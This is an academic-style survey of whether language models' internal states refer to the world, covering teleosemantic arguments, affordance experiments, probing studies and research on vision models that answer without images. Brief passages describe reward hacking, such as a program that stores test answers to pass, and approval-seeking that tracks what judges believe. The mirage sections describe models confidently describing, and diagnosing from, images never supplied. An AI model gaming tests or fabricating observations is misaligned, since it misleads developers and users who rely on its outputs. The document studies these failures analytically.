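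*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the internal states of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu also points out that a rater compares the text with what she already believes, and that only her verdict reaches the model. A model that repeats its raters' mistakes therefore earns their approval, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet instead of a fly goes hungry whatever anyone believes.

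This is a good objection to the claim that preference training selects for truth itself. The judges' beliefs explain which answers training favours even when the judges are wrong, while the facts explain it only when the judges are right. Still, a pupil who learns from her teacher's marks that Canberra is Australia's capital is in much the same position, since the marks depend on the teacher's beliefs, which usually depend on the facts. Her thoughts are nevertheless about Canberra, not about her teacher.

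Even if the objection succeeds completely, the model's states would represent what people believe about Australia. Those beliefs are part of the world outside the text, so the states would still have referential grounding, but they would be about something other than what Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose.

Unlike the model, the pupil can look at an atlas or visit Canberra. Training on code gives a model something similar. The model writes a function, a computer runs it on test inputs, and the reward depends on the result. A program that crashes will crash whatever a rater believes about it, so the model earns the reward through information about what code does. This kind of training supplies the link between programs and their outputs that Bender and Koller's Java example left out, and it supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument better than their own example of factual accuracy.

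The argument does not extend very far beyond programs, though. States that training selects in this way are about code and numbers, not dogs or cities. People also choose the tests. If a function is meant to sort any list but is tested on only three, a program that stores the three answers will pass. Training then selects for passing the tests, which is an objective fact about the program but not the one the developers wanted.

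Training on checked answers removes the worry only where the check doesn't depend on what someone believes. A computer can check a sum or a formal proof by working through it. The answer key to a geography quiz records what its author thought, so it can contain the same mistakes a judge would make.

### Prediction without judges

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes connect a model's states to the world. Pre-training reduces the quantity

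L = −Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

which is also, in effect, the number of bits it takes to store the text using the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one to which it gave 1/8 costs three. Better prediction therefore means better compression. There are far more ways to describe an event than there are events to describe. Thousands of different sentences could report that it rained in Paris on Tuesday, and a model can store them more compactly if it keeps track of the rain and of how people talk about rain. Training should then favour states that track whatever lies behind the text.

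The clearest evidence comes from models trained to predict moves in a board game, which also learned to track the position on the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the argument is most plausible in formal domains like this one, and they are right to be cautious. Every move in the training transcripts is legal, so an internal state that tracks the true position is the most useful one for prediction. But ordinary text contains mistakes, and a model that predicts it well must predict those too.

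*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that although a true internal model of the world may well help a language model predict text, its states are not flawed simply because they are false. They should be judged by how well they help to model the data. If most writers say that Napoleon was tiny, a model that has absorbed the error can predict their sentences as well as one that represents both his real height and the popular mistake about it. In that case, training to predict text does not particularly favor the true representation.

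Finding a pattern inside a model also doesn't by itself show what the pattern represents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models with different architectures can arrange their internal states in similar ways without being sensitive to the same property of their input. Interventions like those on grammatical number show that a model uses a state, but to satisfy the selection condition, experimenters would also have to show that training kept the state because of the information it carries.

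Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that examples in a prompt may also provide grounding. A model that is given several colour words paired with their numerical colour codes can work out the task and continue it, and they think this may briefly give some of its internal states a function that depends on real colours. This stretches the idea of selection a long way, because such states last only as long as the task and have almost no history of proving useful.

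### How meaning arrived and whether it is there

Floridi and colleagues object that a model never gets beyond language. It learns "second-order regularities", patterns in how people describe the world, and has no access to the patterns they are describing. A person who learns that Paris is the capital of France can then check the sentence against the facts. On this view, any reference in the model's words derives from the people who wrote the corpus.

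Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model depends on those people but deny that this settles whether its representations have meaning now, because how they acquired meaning is a separate question. If you learned everything you know about uranium from a textbook, its author connected your thoughts to uranium, but you no longer need the author to interpret them. Nor does learning patterns in descriptions rule out learning about what they describe. A doctor who studies X-rays learns about bones by learning patterns in images.

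The reply depends on the selection condition, which Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier does not meet. If training gives a model's states such functions, the model itself has the grounding it inherited from the writers of its training text. Otherwise, Floridi and colleagues are right that only the writers have it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument therefore depends heavily on a model's training history. They illustrate this with a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would answer every question exactly as the trained model does, but they hold that its states would refer to nothing, because no training gave them a function. The name comes from an older thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates a perfect duplicate of a person.

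*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats the older Swampman case as a challenge to evolutionary theories, because the duplicate has the right internal organisation and lacks only the history. It adds that such a system could acquire content once it began to learn from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that even brief further training could start to give the Swamp LLM's states functions.

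The theory implies that two identical sets of numbers could differ in whether they mean anything. This is odd, and some people will take it as a reason to reject the theory. If the theory is right, no one can show that a model is grounded just by testing its outputs or inspecting its weights. They would also need to know how its developers trained it.

### Models of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model represents, in the sense that a map represents a city. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon if it is inaccurate or if a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, so neither resemblance nor the user's intention determines what it represents. Ruyant argues that representation depends instead on norms of appropriate use, which a language model's makers set when they filter its training text and fine-tune it on human ratings. He concludes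 that the model represents a class of appropriate text. On his account, someone who talks to a chatbot uses it to imagine how a conversation of that kind would go, and tracking truth is not one of the model's functions.

Ruyant gives three reasons, which he concedes are debatable, to deny that models represent the world directly. First, some tokens are fragments of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" when a model splits "undesired", and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a fragment of a thing. Second, developers train the models on text, though they could have used data about the world if they had wanted to model it. Third, developers call them language models. The first reason is the weakest, because Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned with internal states that combine information from many tokens. The word "dog" also stands for a dog even though its letters don't stand for parts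 of one.

Much of Ruyant's conclusion is compatible with theirs. He mentions that researchers use mice as models of the human body. A mouse in a drug trial can represent human patients because of how researchers use it, while cells in its visual cortex represent edges. Similarly, a language model could represent appropriate text for its users and still have internal states that represent cities.

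The real disagreement is about truth, where Ruyant's own account counts against his position. He includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text. If a model's makers train it to be accurate, a false answer is inappropriate by their standards, and accuracy is part of the model's purpose.

### Grounding as something organisms do

Cojocariu thinks the debate should start with experience rather than language. A cat hunting a mouse follows the mouse's position and speed without words and, in his view, without representing anything. A child who learns the word "cat" has already met cats, and the word attaches to that experience. On his account, organisms achieve grounding through encounters that matter to them, and language coordinates with it afterwards. A model starts with words and cannot make up for the missing encounters by becoming more skilled with them.

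He argues that teleosemantics works for frogs because the world does the selecting, the frog's own needs set the standard, and its survival is at stake. With a language model, selection works through text, human raters set the standard, and success means producing suitable language.

A borrowed standard does not seem to be a problem in itself. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs because kerbs matter to its owner, and something in the dog still tracks kerbs. Cojocariu could reply that the dog sees the kerb, so his objection rests mainly on the claim that models learn only through text. Training on code that must run is a partial exception, since a computer, not a human reader, determines the result. He could still object that the model has nothing at stake, but he accepts that philosophers have extended teleosemantics from evolution to learning, and a learner can be right or wrong about things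 that don't affect its survival.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, and "heavy" and "light" shift because gravity is 0.38 times as strong. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it trains on text the settlers have written. The example shows that a model's stored associations don't reflect changes that nobody has reported to it, but not that its words fail to refer. A relative on Earth might give the same advice in a letter and still mean something by it. The settlers could also tell the model that they are on Mars.

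He also likens a language model to a map drawn from other maps, which preserves the geography without a visit to the terrain. This comparison doesn't help his case either, because such a map is still a map of that terrain.

His empirical evidence is that models group sentences about particular encounters, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", more tightly than general ones, such as "dogs are social animals". He takes this as a trace of the writers' experience in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also expect text to carry such traces, so the finding doesn't favour either side.

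Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish grounding from a good enough mastery of language. If grounding requires experience, he may be right. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models experience anything, so his conclusion addresses Searle's question about understanding more than their question about reference.

### What carries the content

Rhee agrees that reference doesn't require senses or a body, but finds the idea of a representation "hooking onto" a thing too thin. It suggests a link from one word to one object, which he calls referential atomism. Nobody can observe such a link in another person. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can tell it apart from other places, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to it later in the conversation.

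A language model has no single link of this kind either. Its information about Paris is spread over many numbers that are also used for other topics, and the surrounding text affects which parts of that information become active. Rhee therefore thinks an account of grounding must explain how training turns patterns in human language into weights and activations. He cites evidence of internal features that correspond to particular entities, but calls it indirect.

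This is a problem for the selection condition. A neuroscientist can point to the cell that detects an edge, but one training update can change a vast number of weights, so it is hard to say which state training selected and for what. Rhee's profiles help describe the state, but they do not replace selection. A model could use a word consistently but wrongly, so something still has to determine what it was supposed to get right.

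Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related problem in their blog post. Many AI systems now combine a language model with search tools, stored memory and the ability to run code, and it is unclear which part has the content. It could be the model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning module or a series of actions over time. If an agent reads an email and saves a note that a client has moved to Lyon, the note is about the client, but training did not select anything in the model to track her. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

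They also consider the possibility that a model's states have content that does not match human concepts. A model's training differs greatly from a human life, and the model may track features that are useful for prediction or reward but don't correspond to our categories. One such feature might be "the answer a careful judge would approve", which coincides with the truth on most questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks should explain error and help predict what happens when experimenters alter a state. By that standard, researchers could investigate whether preference training has made a state track the truth or human opinion by examining how the state behaves on questions where the judges were confidently wrong.

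## 2000 to 2026: what experiments show about text, images and action

Harnad thought a lack of grounding might show up as strange mistakes about ordinary things. Psychologists tested a version of this idea two decades before ChatGPT. Later experimenters looked inside models for states that match the world, and gave models images or robot bodies to see what difference this made.

### New uses for familiar objects

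After wading barefoot in a lake, a man can dry his feet with his shirt but not with his glasses. People see this at once, even if they have never heard of anyone using a shirt as a towel. The psychologist James Gibson called the actions that an object makes possible for a particular body "affordances". Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, argued that people work out affordances from their experience of objects and of their own bodies, and that text statistics cannot replace this experience.

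They tested latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method from the 1990s that gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers based on which texts it appears in. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similarly the words are used, and is close to 0 for words that appear in unrelated texts. LSA represents a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words.

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short stories with three endings each. In one story, Mike is freezing on a windy street and can't afford a scarf, so he buys something else to cover his face. Twenty-four students rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The table shows the average ratings across all the stories from the students who judged sense before anything else.

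| Object in the ending | Mike's story | LSA cosine between object and purpose | Mean rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unusual but workable | newspaper | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable | matchbook | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Usual | ski-mask | 0.25 | 6.10 |

By LSA's measure, newspapers and matchbooks are equally unrelated to faces, but the students easily told the two endings apart. A second experiment used the same object in both workable and unworkable endings. In the workable ending, Kate sticks her broom in the air to get chewing gum off a ceiling tile. In the unworkable one, the gum is on a floor tile. People easily told these endings apart too.

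Glenberg and Robertson had chosen the stories so that LSA could not separate the workable objects from the unworkable ones. LSA's failure was therefore part of the design, and their discovery was that people could tell the objects apart. This is good evidence against LSA as a theory of how people understand sentences, but much weaker evidence against text statistics in general, because LSA discards most of the information in a text. Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Burgess disputed their conclusion in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000), a reply the journal printed directly after their paper.

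In two experiments in *Constraint on covariation*, Glenberg and Mehta put people in the position of such a method by having them study how unnamed features varied together. They argue that words pattern together because of what they mean, and that the patterns alone do not supply the meaning. Their task resembles Harnad's Chinese-Chinese dictionary and has a similar limit, because what people can learn in a short laboratory session is weak evidence of what a network could learn from billions of sentences.

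Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the original stories to the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They measured the surprisal of each object, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the word in that place. Surprisal is higher for less likely words, and pre-training reduces it. BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between workable and unworkable objects. GPT-3, by far the largest of the three, gave the unworkable ones reliably lower probabilities.

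Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one ending per story. Whether an object was workable accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal accounted for 13 per cent. The comparison puts GPT-3 at a slight disadvantage, because surprisal measures how likely people are to write a sentence, whereas the students judged whether it made sense. A sentence can make sense and still be very unlikely.

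The cause of the gap is also uncertain. According to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, a 2022 workshop report, Glenberg hypothesizes that people simulate the situation using their senses and muscles, which the models cannot do. Jones and colleagues point out that the models may also have lacked other things, such as a capacity for deliberate reasoning. They cite a study in which Johns and Jones reproduced the human pattern on these stories by adding people's ratings of how things look and feel to a text-based method. If that explains the gap, the earlier methods lacked information about objects, which people could supply in writing without giving the method a body.

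GPT-4, released in 2023, did better. The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* notes that GPT-4 could still make mistakes about objects it was unlikely to have read about. For example, the model answered that if a cup and a light bulb both had their bottoms cut off, the cup would hold water better, although the bulb can hold water when turned upside down.

All of these models predate 2025, so their failures are evidence only about older systems. The results count against the claim that models can never learn affordances from text, since GPT-3 picked up a difference that LSA had missed and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. Single trick questions are poor evidence, because anyone can keep inventing them until a model gets one wrong. A fairer test would fix a list of altered objects in advance and compare the model's error rate with people's.

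Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models and model variants about an invented object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to imagine a story with a kluben in it, say what emotions it might have and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light. Oka scored the answers for qualities such as creativity, coherence and style, and several commercial models did consistently well. Unlike the question about the cup, these questions have no right answer, since there are no klubens to check an answer against. One would expect any fluent writer to score well, whether or not the writer's words are connected to anything.

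### Ratings of smell and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked how well text conveys different parts of a word's meaning. They took about 4,442 words that people had rated in two large surveys and gave four models the same rating instructions. Some questions, such as how exciting the idea of a flower is or how easy it is to picture, did not ask directly about the senses. Others asked how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

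People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of people as their benchmark. The table shows how many kinds of rating gave no evidence that a model and a person agreed less than two people did.

| Model | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

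The two models also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, matched people better on features related to vision and touch. The result for touch suggests that information from pictures can help with other senses. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so the images may not account for the whole improvement.

The study came out in 2025 but tested older models, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The general pattern is plausible for any system that learns mostly from text, because people seldom write about what their torso does when they smell a flower. The pattern is evidence about what information the models had learned, but it doesn't show whether "flower" in a model's output refers to flowers. Matching people's answers on every question also wouldn't mean that a model had smelled a flower.

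### Boards, maps and the permutation problem

Ratings and stories test only a model's output, which could be right for many reasons. Researchers can rule some of these out by looking inside the model. The best-known examples are models that predict moves in a board game. To find out whether such a model keeps track of the position, researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to read the position from the model's internal states. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also alter the internal states, for instance to encode a piece of the other colour. They then check whether the predicted moves change to fit the altered position. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that these models encode positions in ways that affect their outputs.

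The board-game results are strong evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce more than a table of which moves tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such findings make it increasingly difficult to describe language models as mere imitators of linguistic patterns. They caution that interpreting the findings requires a theory of understanding, and that models differ from people in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. A board-game model, too, could track the position and also rely on rules of thumb that ignore it, so an intervention that changes some of its predictions does not show that it always uses the position.

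Even if it always did, we would still need to know what makes the state a representation of a board. Consider a game in which two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9. Nobody can pick a number twice, and the first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Now write the numbers in a square:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15, and no other set of three of its numbers does. Picking numbers is therefore equivalent to playing noughts and crosses on this square. The record "5, 2, 6, 4" could come from either game, and a model trained on such records would develop the same internal states whichever game had produced the records. A researcher might find a representation of a three-by-three board inside the model even if the players had only called out numbers. Because the structure of the model's state fits both games,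 something else has to determine which game the state is about.

The same problem affects a proposal by the philosopher Anders Søgaard for connecting words with things. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz describes evidence that a language model's vectors for words and a vision model's vectors for objects can have the same geometry, so a linear mapping can turn one set into the other. Søgaard argues that a system that learned this mapping could ground its words in non-linguistic representations of the things they refer to.

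Suppose that each vector has only two numbers:

| | Word vector | Picture vector |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Fork | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Cloud | (−3, −3) | (−3, −3) |

One linear mapping swaps the two numbers in each vector, which sends "spoon" to the pictures of spoons, while another leaves the numbers as they are, which sends "spoon" to the pictures of forks. Both mappings put every word exactly on a picture and preserve the distances between words, so one cannot tell from the geometry alone which mapping is correct.

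Søgaard's partial answer is that real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and there are thousands of words, so a perfect symmetry like this one is unlikely, and the best overall match may well pair most words with the right pictures. But finding the right pairs doesn't explain what makes them right. Glenberg and Robertson cite Putnam's argument that any system of relations among symbols fits many different sets of things, if we reassign the relations along with the objects. Suppose "spoons" stands for forks, "forks" for spoons, and "have prongs" for having a bowl. "Forks have prongs" is still true, and "spoons have prongs" is still false. Adding more sentences about cutlery doesn't solve this permutation problem, because we can reinterpret their words in the same way.

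Eichholtz makes three objections to Søgaard. The first is that the suggested alignment methods introduce "semantic contamination". For example, a researcher who gave the system a few correct pairs of words and pictures to start from would be supplying the connection the system was meant to find. The second is that sharing a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and the permutation problem supports this objection. The third is that the system's vectors could not have the right history and norms. This objection is the least secure, because Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can provide both, and Eichholtz would have to show that it cannot do so here.

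If a model's vectors for cities were arranged roughly as the cities are on a map, this would show that text contains a good deal of geographic information. It would not by itself show that the vectors represent the places rather than how people write about them. That would depend on whether the model uses the arrangement and why training preserved it.

The permutation problem applies to people as well as machines. A person's thoughts about spoons and forks also have a structure that could be shuffled in the same way. So for both people and models, reference has to depend on something besides structure, such as causes, history or use.

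### How a model links a word to a scene

Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, who developed LSA, suggested in 1997 that a few pictures would be enough to connect its words to the world. In their example, LSA could learn to associate the word "rabbit" with rabbits if its training texts were supplemented with pictures of scenes with and without rabbits. Glenberg and Robertson objected that LSA would first have to identify which pictures contained rabbits.

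Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, examined how a network might learn such connections by itself. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of speech with young children, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. Before training, nothing linked the "book" in the note "child takes book from mother" to the spoken word "book", so the model had to learn the connection from the transcripts.

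The test used 100 common nouns. After a note that a child had asked for a new book, the model had to predict the next word in "I love this". Wu and colleagues then replaced the book in the note with a toy or some other object, and compared the surprisal of "book" in the two cases:

G = average of [surprisal of the word after a different object − surprisal of the word after the matching object]

If the matching note raises the probability of "book" from 1 to 8 per cent, the gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A positive gain means the model uses the scene to predict the speech.

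Transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, developed a clear gain, while LSTMs, an older kind, developed hardly any. At first the gain was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared close together in the training text. Later this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing, so the models were doing more than counting how often the tokens occurred together.

Wu and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which separately pass information between tokens. In a 12-layer model, an average of about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, mainly carried information from the object in the note to the place where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised the average surprisal of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves its probability. Switching off the same number of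 other heads left the surprisal almost unchanged, at 4.76.

The intervention shows that these heads help connect the two tokens. It is less clear that this amounts to symbol grounding, because someone had to write "book" in the notes, so one symbol leads to another, as in Harnad's dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe this version of the experiment as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to each other.

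Their second version addresses part of this worry. They replaced the notes with photographs, which they passed through a vision network trained on images without text. For the mismatched cases, they used an image generator to repaint the part of the photograph that showed the object. The gain was smaller but still clear. Switching off the corresponding heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11.

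Here the information comes from an image, and nobody told the model which part of the image showed a book. But people wrote the accompanying dialogues about those photographs, so they still paired the words with scenes. A proponent of the circumvention view can therefore treat the photographs as another kind of human content. The models were also small. Wu and colleagues found similar attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a larger model that handles images, but have not yet systematically tested what those heads do.

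### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model that can use an image does not always do so. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without attaching any, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted a response as a mirage if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that developers often use in tests, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

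The descriptions included details such as the numbers on car licence plates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying an image. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model named diseases more often, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Such a diagnosis could cause serious harm if a user's image had failed to upload.

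Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard tests of visual understanding. Four models kept, on average, 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had achieved with the images. This figure can mislead because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 60 per cent with images and 50 per cent without them keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy, even though its score without images is no better than chance.

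The result holds after correcting for lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent with the images and about 44 per cent without them. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, since each question has five possible answers. More than half of the model's advantage over guessing therefore came from something other than the images.

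Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had learned to infer the likely answers from the wording of the questions. The model cannot see X-rays, so a high score on this test is no evidence that a system has looked at one.

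To get a cleaner test, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, on which GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images. This low score does not show that GPT-5.1 made almost no use of the images. If three models guessed independently at random, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, at least one would be right on 49 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the procedure removes many good questions by chance. It also keeps the questions whose wording misled all three models, which is probably why GPT-5.1 scored below chance. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned tests are for comparing models with each other and do not measure how much any model uses the images.

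Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested a larger set of 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples and also found high rates of mirages, from 57.3 to 75.0 per cent. They built a separate checker that compares the question with the image and withholds the answer if the two don't match. Its best version reduced the rate to 6.4 per cent without changing the model itself.

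In this research, an answer is "grounded" if it depends on the image the user supplied. This is closer to epistemic grounding than to reference, and a mirage, like any other error, does not show that a model's words refer to nothing. But mirages do undermine the idea that giving a language model images automatically grounds its words. If a model learned to answer questions about X-rays without using the X-rays, then training did not select its internal states for carrying information from them.

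### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way developers train such models. In ordinary training, the model sees an image V and a question Q, and the training procedure raises the probability of the answer A. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their losses is

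L(ignores image) − L(uses image) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once you know the question. If 90 per cent of the answers to "Is there a fracture?" are "yes" and the image always determines the answer, the image adds 0.47 bits. If 99 per cent are "yes", it adds only 0.08 bits, and training does very little to make the model use the image. The training examples also always come with a suitable image, so training never penalises the model for answering when the image is missing.

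Ahmed and colleagues therefore showed models each training question four times, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. In the last three cases, the correct response was to decline. Across ten models, some of which they trained more than once, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. But the training also led models to decline sometimes when the image was fine. In four training runs of one model, this happened with 3.5 to 25 per cent of valid images.

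Their theory explains only part of this success. They prove that rewarding a model for telling right images from wrong ones rules out ignoring the image. But when they trained a model with exactly the reward in the proof, mirages stayed near their original rate. The improvement came mainly from the examples with blank and wrong images, and generic training in refusing to answer did not produce it. This fits the view that the information in a model's states depends on what was useful during training. It also suggests that mirages result from training and can be corrected, rather than being a limit on what such models can do.

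### Telling a shortcut from a grounded response

An obvious way to test whether a model uses an image is to ask the same question with and without it and compare the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label responses, then looks in the model's internal states for signs of a mirage, an answer given without using the image. It treats the label as a proxy because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. If a model answers "yes" both times, it may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image and reached the same answer it would have guessed without it.

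Pairs of images with opposite answers avoid this ambiguity. For example, a model could be asked whether a mug is to the left of a plate in two photographs, one with the mug on the left and one with it on the right. A model that ignores the photographs and answers consistently will give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right. If a point requires getting both right, it scores zero, however well it has learned which answer is more common. Flipping a coin for each answer would earn the point a quarter of the time. One can also test whether the answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the tablecloth, and whether the model answers that there is no mug when the mug is removed.

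The same design works for text. A model asked whether a cup would hold water should change its answer when told that someone has cut off the bottom. If the answer stays the same, it comes from an association between cups and water. Wu and colleagues' method also checks inside the model. If switching off the path from the image to the answer makes no difference, the answer didn't come from the image.

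A model that passes all these tests responds to the relevant facts in the cases tested, and behaviour can show little more than that. As the number game illustrates, passing does not establish what the model's states are about. To establish that, we would also need to know why the model has those states, and images matter less to this question than what the model learns to do with them.

### Models that act

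Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. A model that takes in pixels might learn only patterns among pixels. A language model that turns spoken requests into commands for a separate robot controller gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves. Their view matches Searle's answer to the robot reply, but unlike Searle, they think the right kind of training would make a difference.

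Coelho Mollo and Millière find the most interesting cases in vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models train jointly on images, language, records of movement and the position of the robot's own body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in a particular way. For example, a state that tracks where a cup is helps the robot pick it up.

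How well the argument works depends on what counts as success in training. A model that only learns to reproduce recorded movements is judged by how closely it matches the recording. That is less of a problem than it was with human judges, because the person who made the recording had to reach for a real cup and would have missed it if they were wrong about where it stood. But if the cup stood in the same place in every recording, a model could do well by learning to reach for that place, a shortcut that moving the cup would expose. Rewarding the robot only when it ends up holding the cup, wherever the cup stands, would satisfy the selection condition more directly.

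A robot that reliably picked out cups and used them would also have some of what Harnad means by direct grounding, at least for "cup". But these models get most of their vocabulary from text, and it is an open question whether what they learn by handling things affects how they use those words. One could test this by training a robot on cups that behave unusually, without describing the difference in words, and then asking it in writing what would happen if someone filled one.

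## December 2025: the argument that language models circumvent the problem

In a December 2025 paper, Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, and that this makes hallucinations inevitable. They compare how a person finds an answer with how a model produces one, and use the comparison to define hallucination. According to the paper, a robot that learned to handle cups would still lack grounding of its own, and so would any current system that gives a language model cameras or search tools.

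### Two routes from a question to an answer

The framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are sets and the arrows are relations, which can link one element to several others. Relations suit the subject because people can phrase one question in many ways, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

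Suppose a person is in a situation h, which covers her question, what she already knows and the circumstances in which she asks. She can reach an answer by either of two routes:

- **Human route:** she consults reliable sources and interprets them. This gives a set of propositions, P_human(h).
- **Model's route:** she writes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, and a trained model produces a string of further tokens, which she interprets. This gives another set of propositions, P_AI(h).

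A proposition here is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On both routes the person does the interpreting. The output "Paris" is only a string of five letters until someone reads it as the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

The model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The soundness set, H*, contains every situation in which the person could have got everything in the model's answer from reliable sources. Floridi and colleagues count the model as hallucinating in all other situations.

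In their example, Alice asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the answer in the sources is light, carbon dioxide and water. The last row of the table shows how their rule about refusals applies to the same question.

| Model's answer | P_AI(h) | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| "Light and carbon dioxide" | {light, carbon dioxide} | Yes |
| "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" | {light, carbon dioxide, soil} | No |
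| Refusal | { } | Yes |

The first answer leaves out water, but the sources support everything in it. It would have failed if the definition had required the two sets to be equal. A refusal contains no propositions, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so a refusal is always sound. Floridi and colleagues welcome this result, because an answer of "I don't know" contains nothing made up. But a chatbot that refused every question would be sound too, so anyone comparing two models by their soundness sets would need to know how often each one answers.

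A model that repeats a mistake its sources share is still sound, so soundness doesn't guarantee truth. A true answer can also count as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asked a customer-service chatbot from the payments company Klarna for help with Python code. Klarna's own documents don't cover Python, so even a correct answer has no support in the sources the chatbot was meant to use.

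The framework also ignores probabilities. P_AI(h) includes every proposition that the model might produce, however unlikely. Since a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, almost any sentence is possible unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Taken literally, the definition would then leave hardly any question in H*, although Floridi and colleagues describe the set as typically large. They suggest adding probabilities as an extension, which any practical use would need in order to distinguish a model that mentions soil in one answer out of a million from one that mentions it in half of them.

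### The same prompt from two people

The person's situation includes facts that may not appear in the prompt. Suppose Priya has just rented a car in Leeds and Marc has just rented one in Lyon. Both ask a chatbot, "What are the rules for driving here?" Reliable sources would tell them:

- P_human(Priya) = {drive on the left, wear a seat belt}
- P_human(Marc) = {drive on the right, wear a seat belt}

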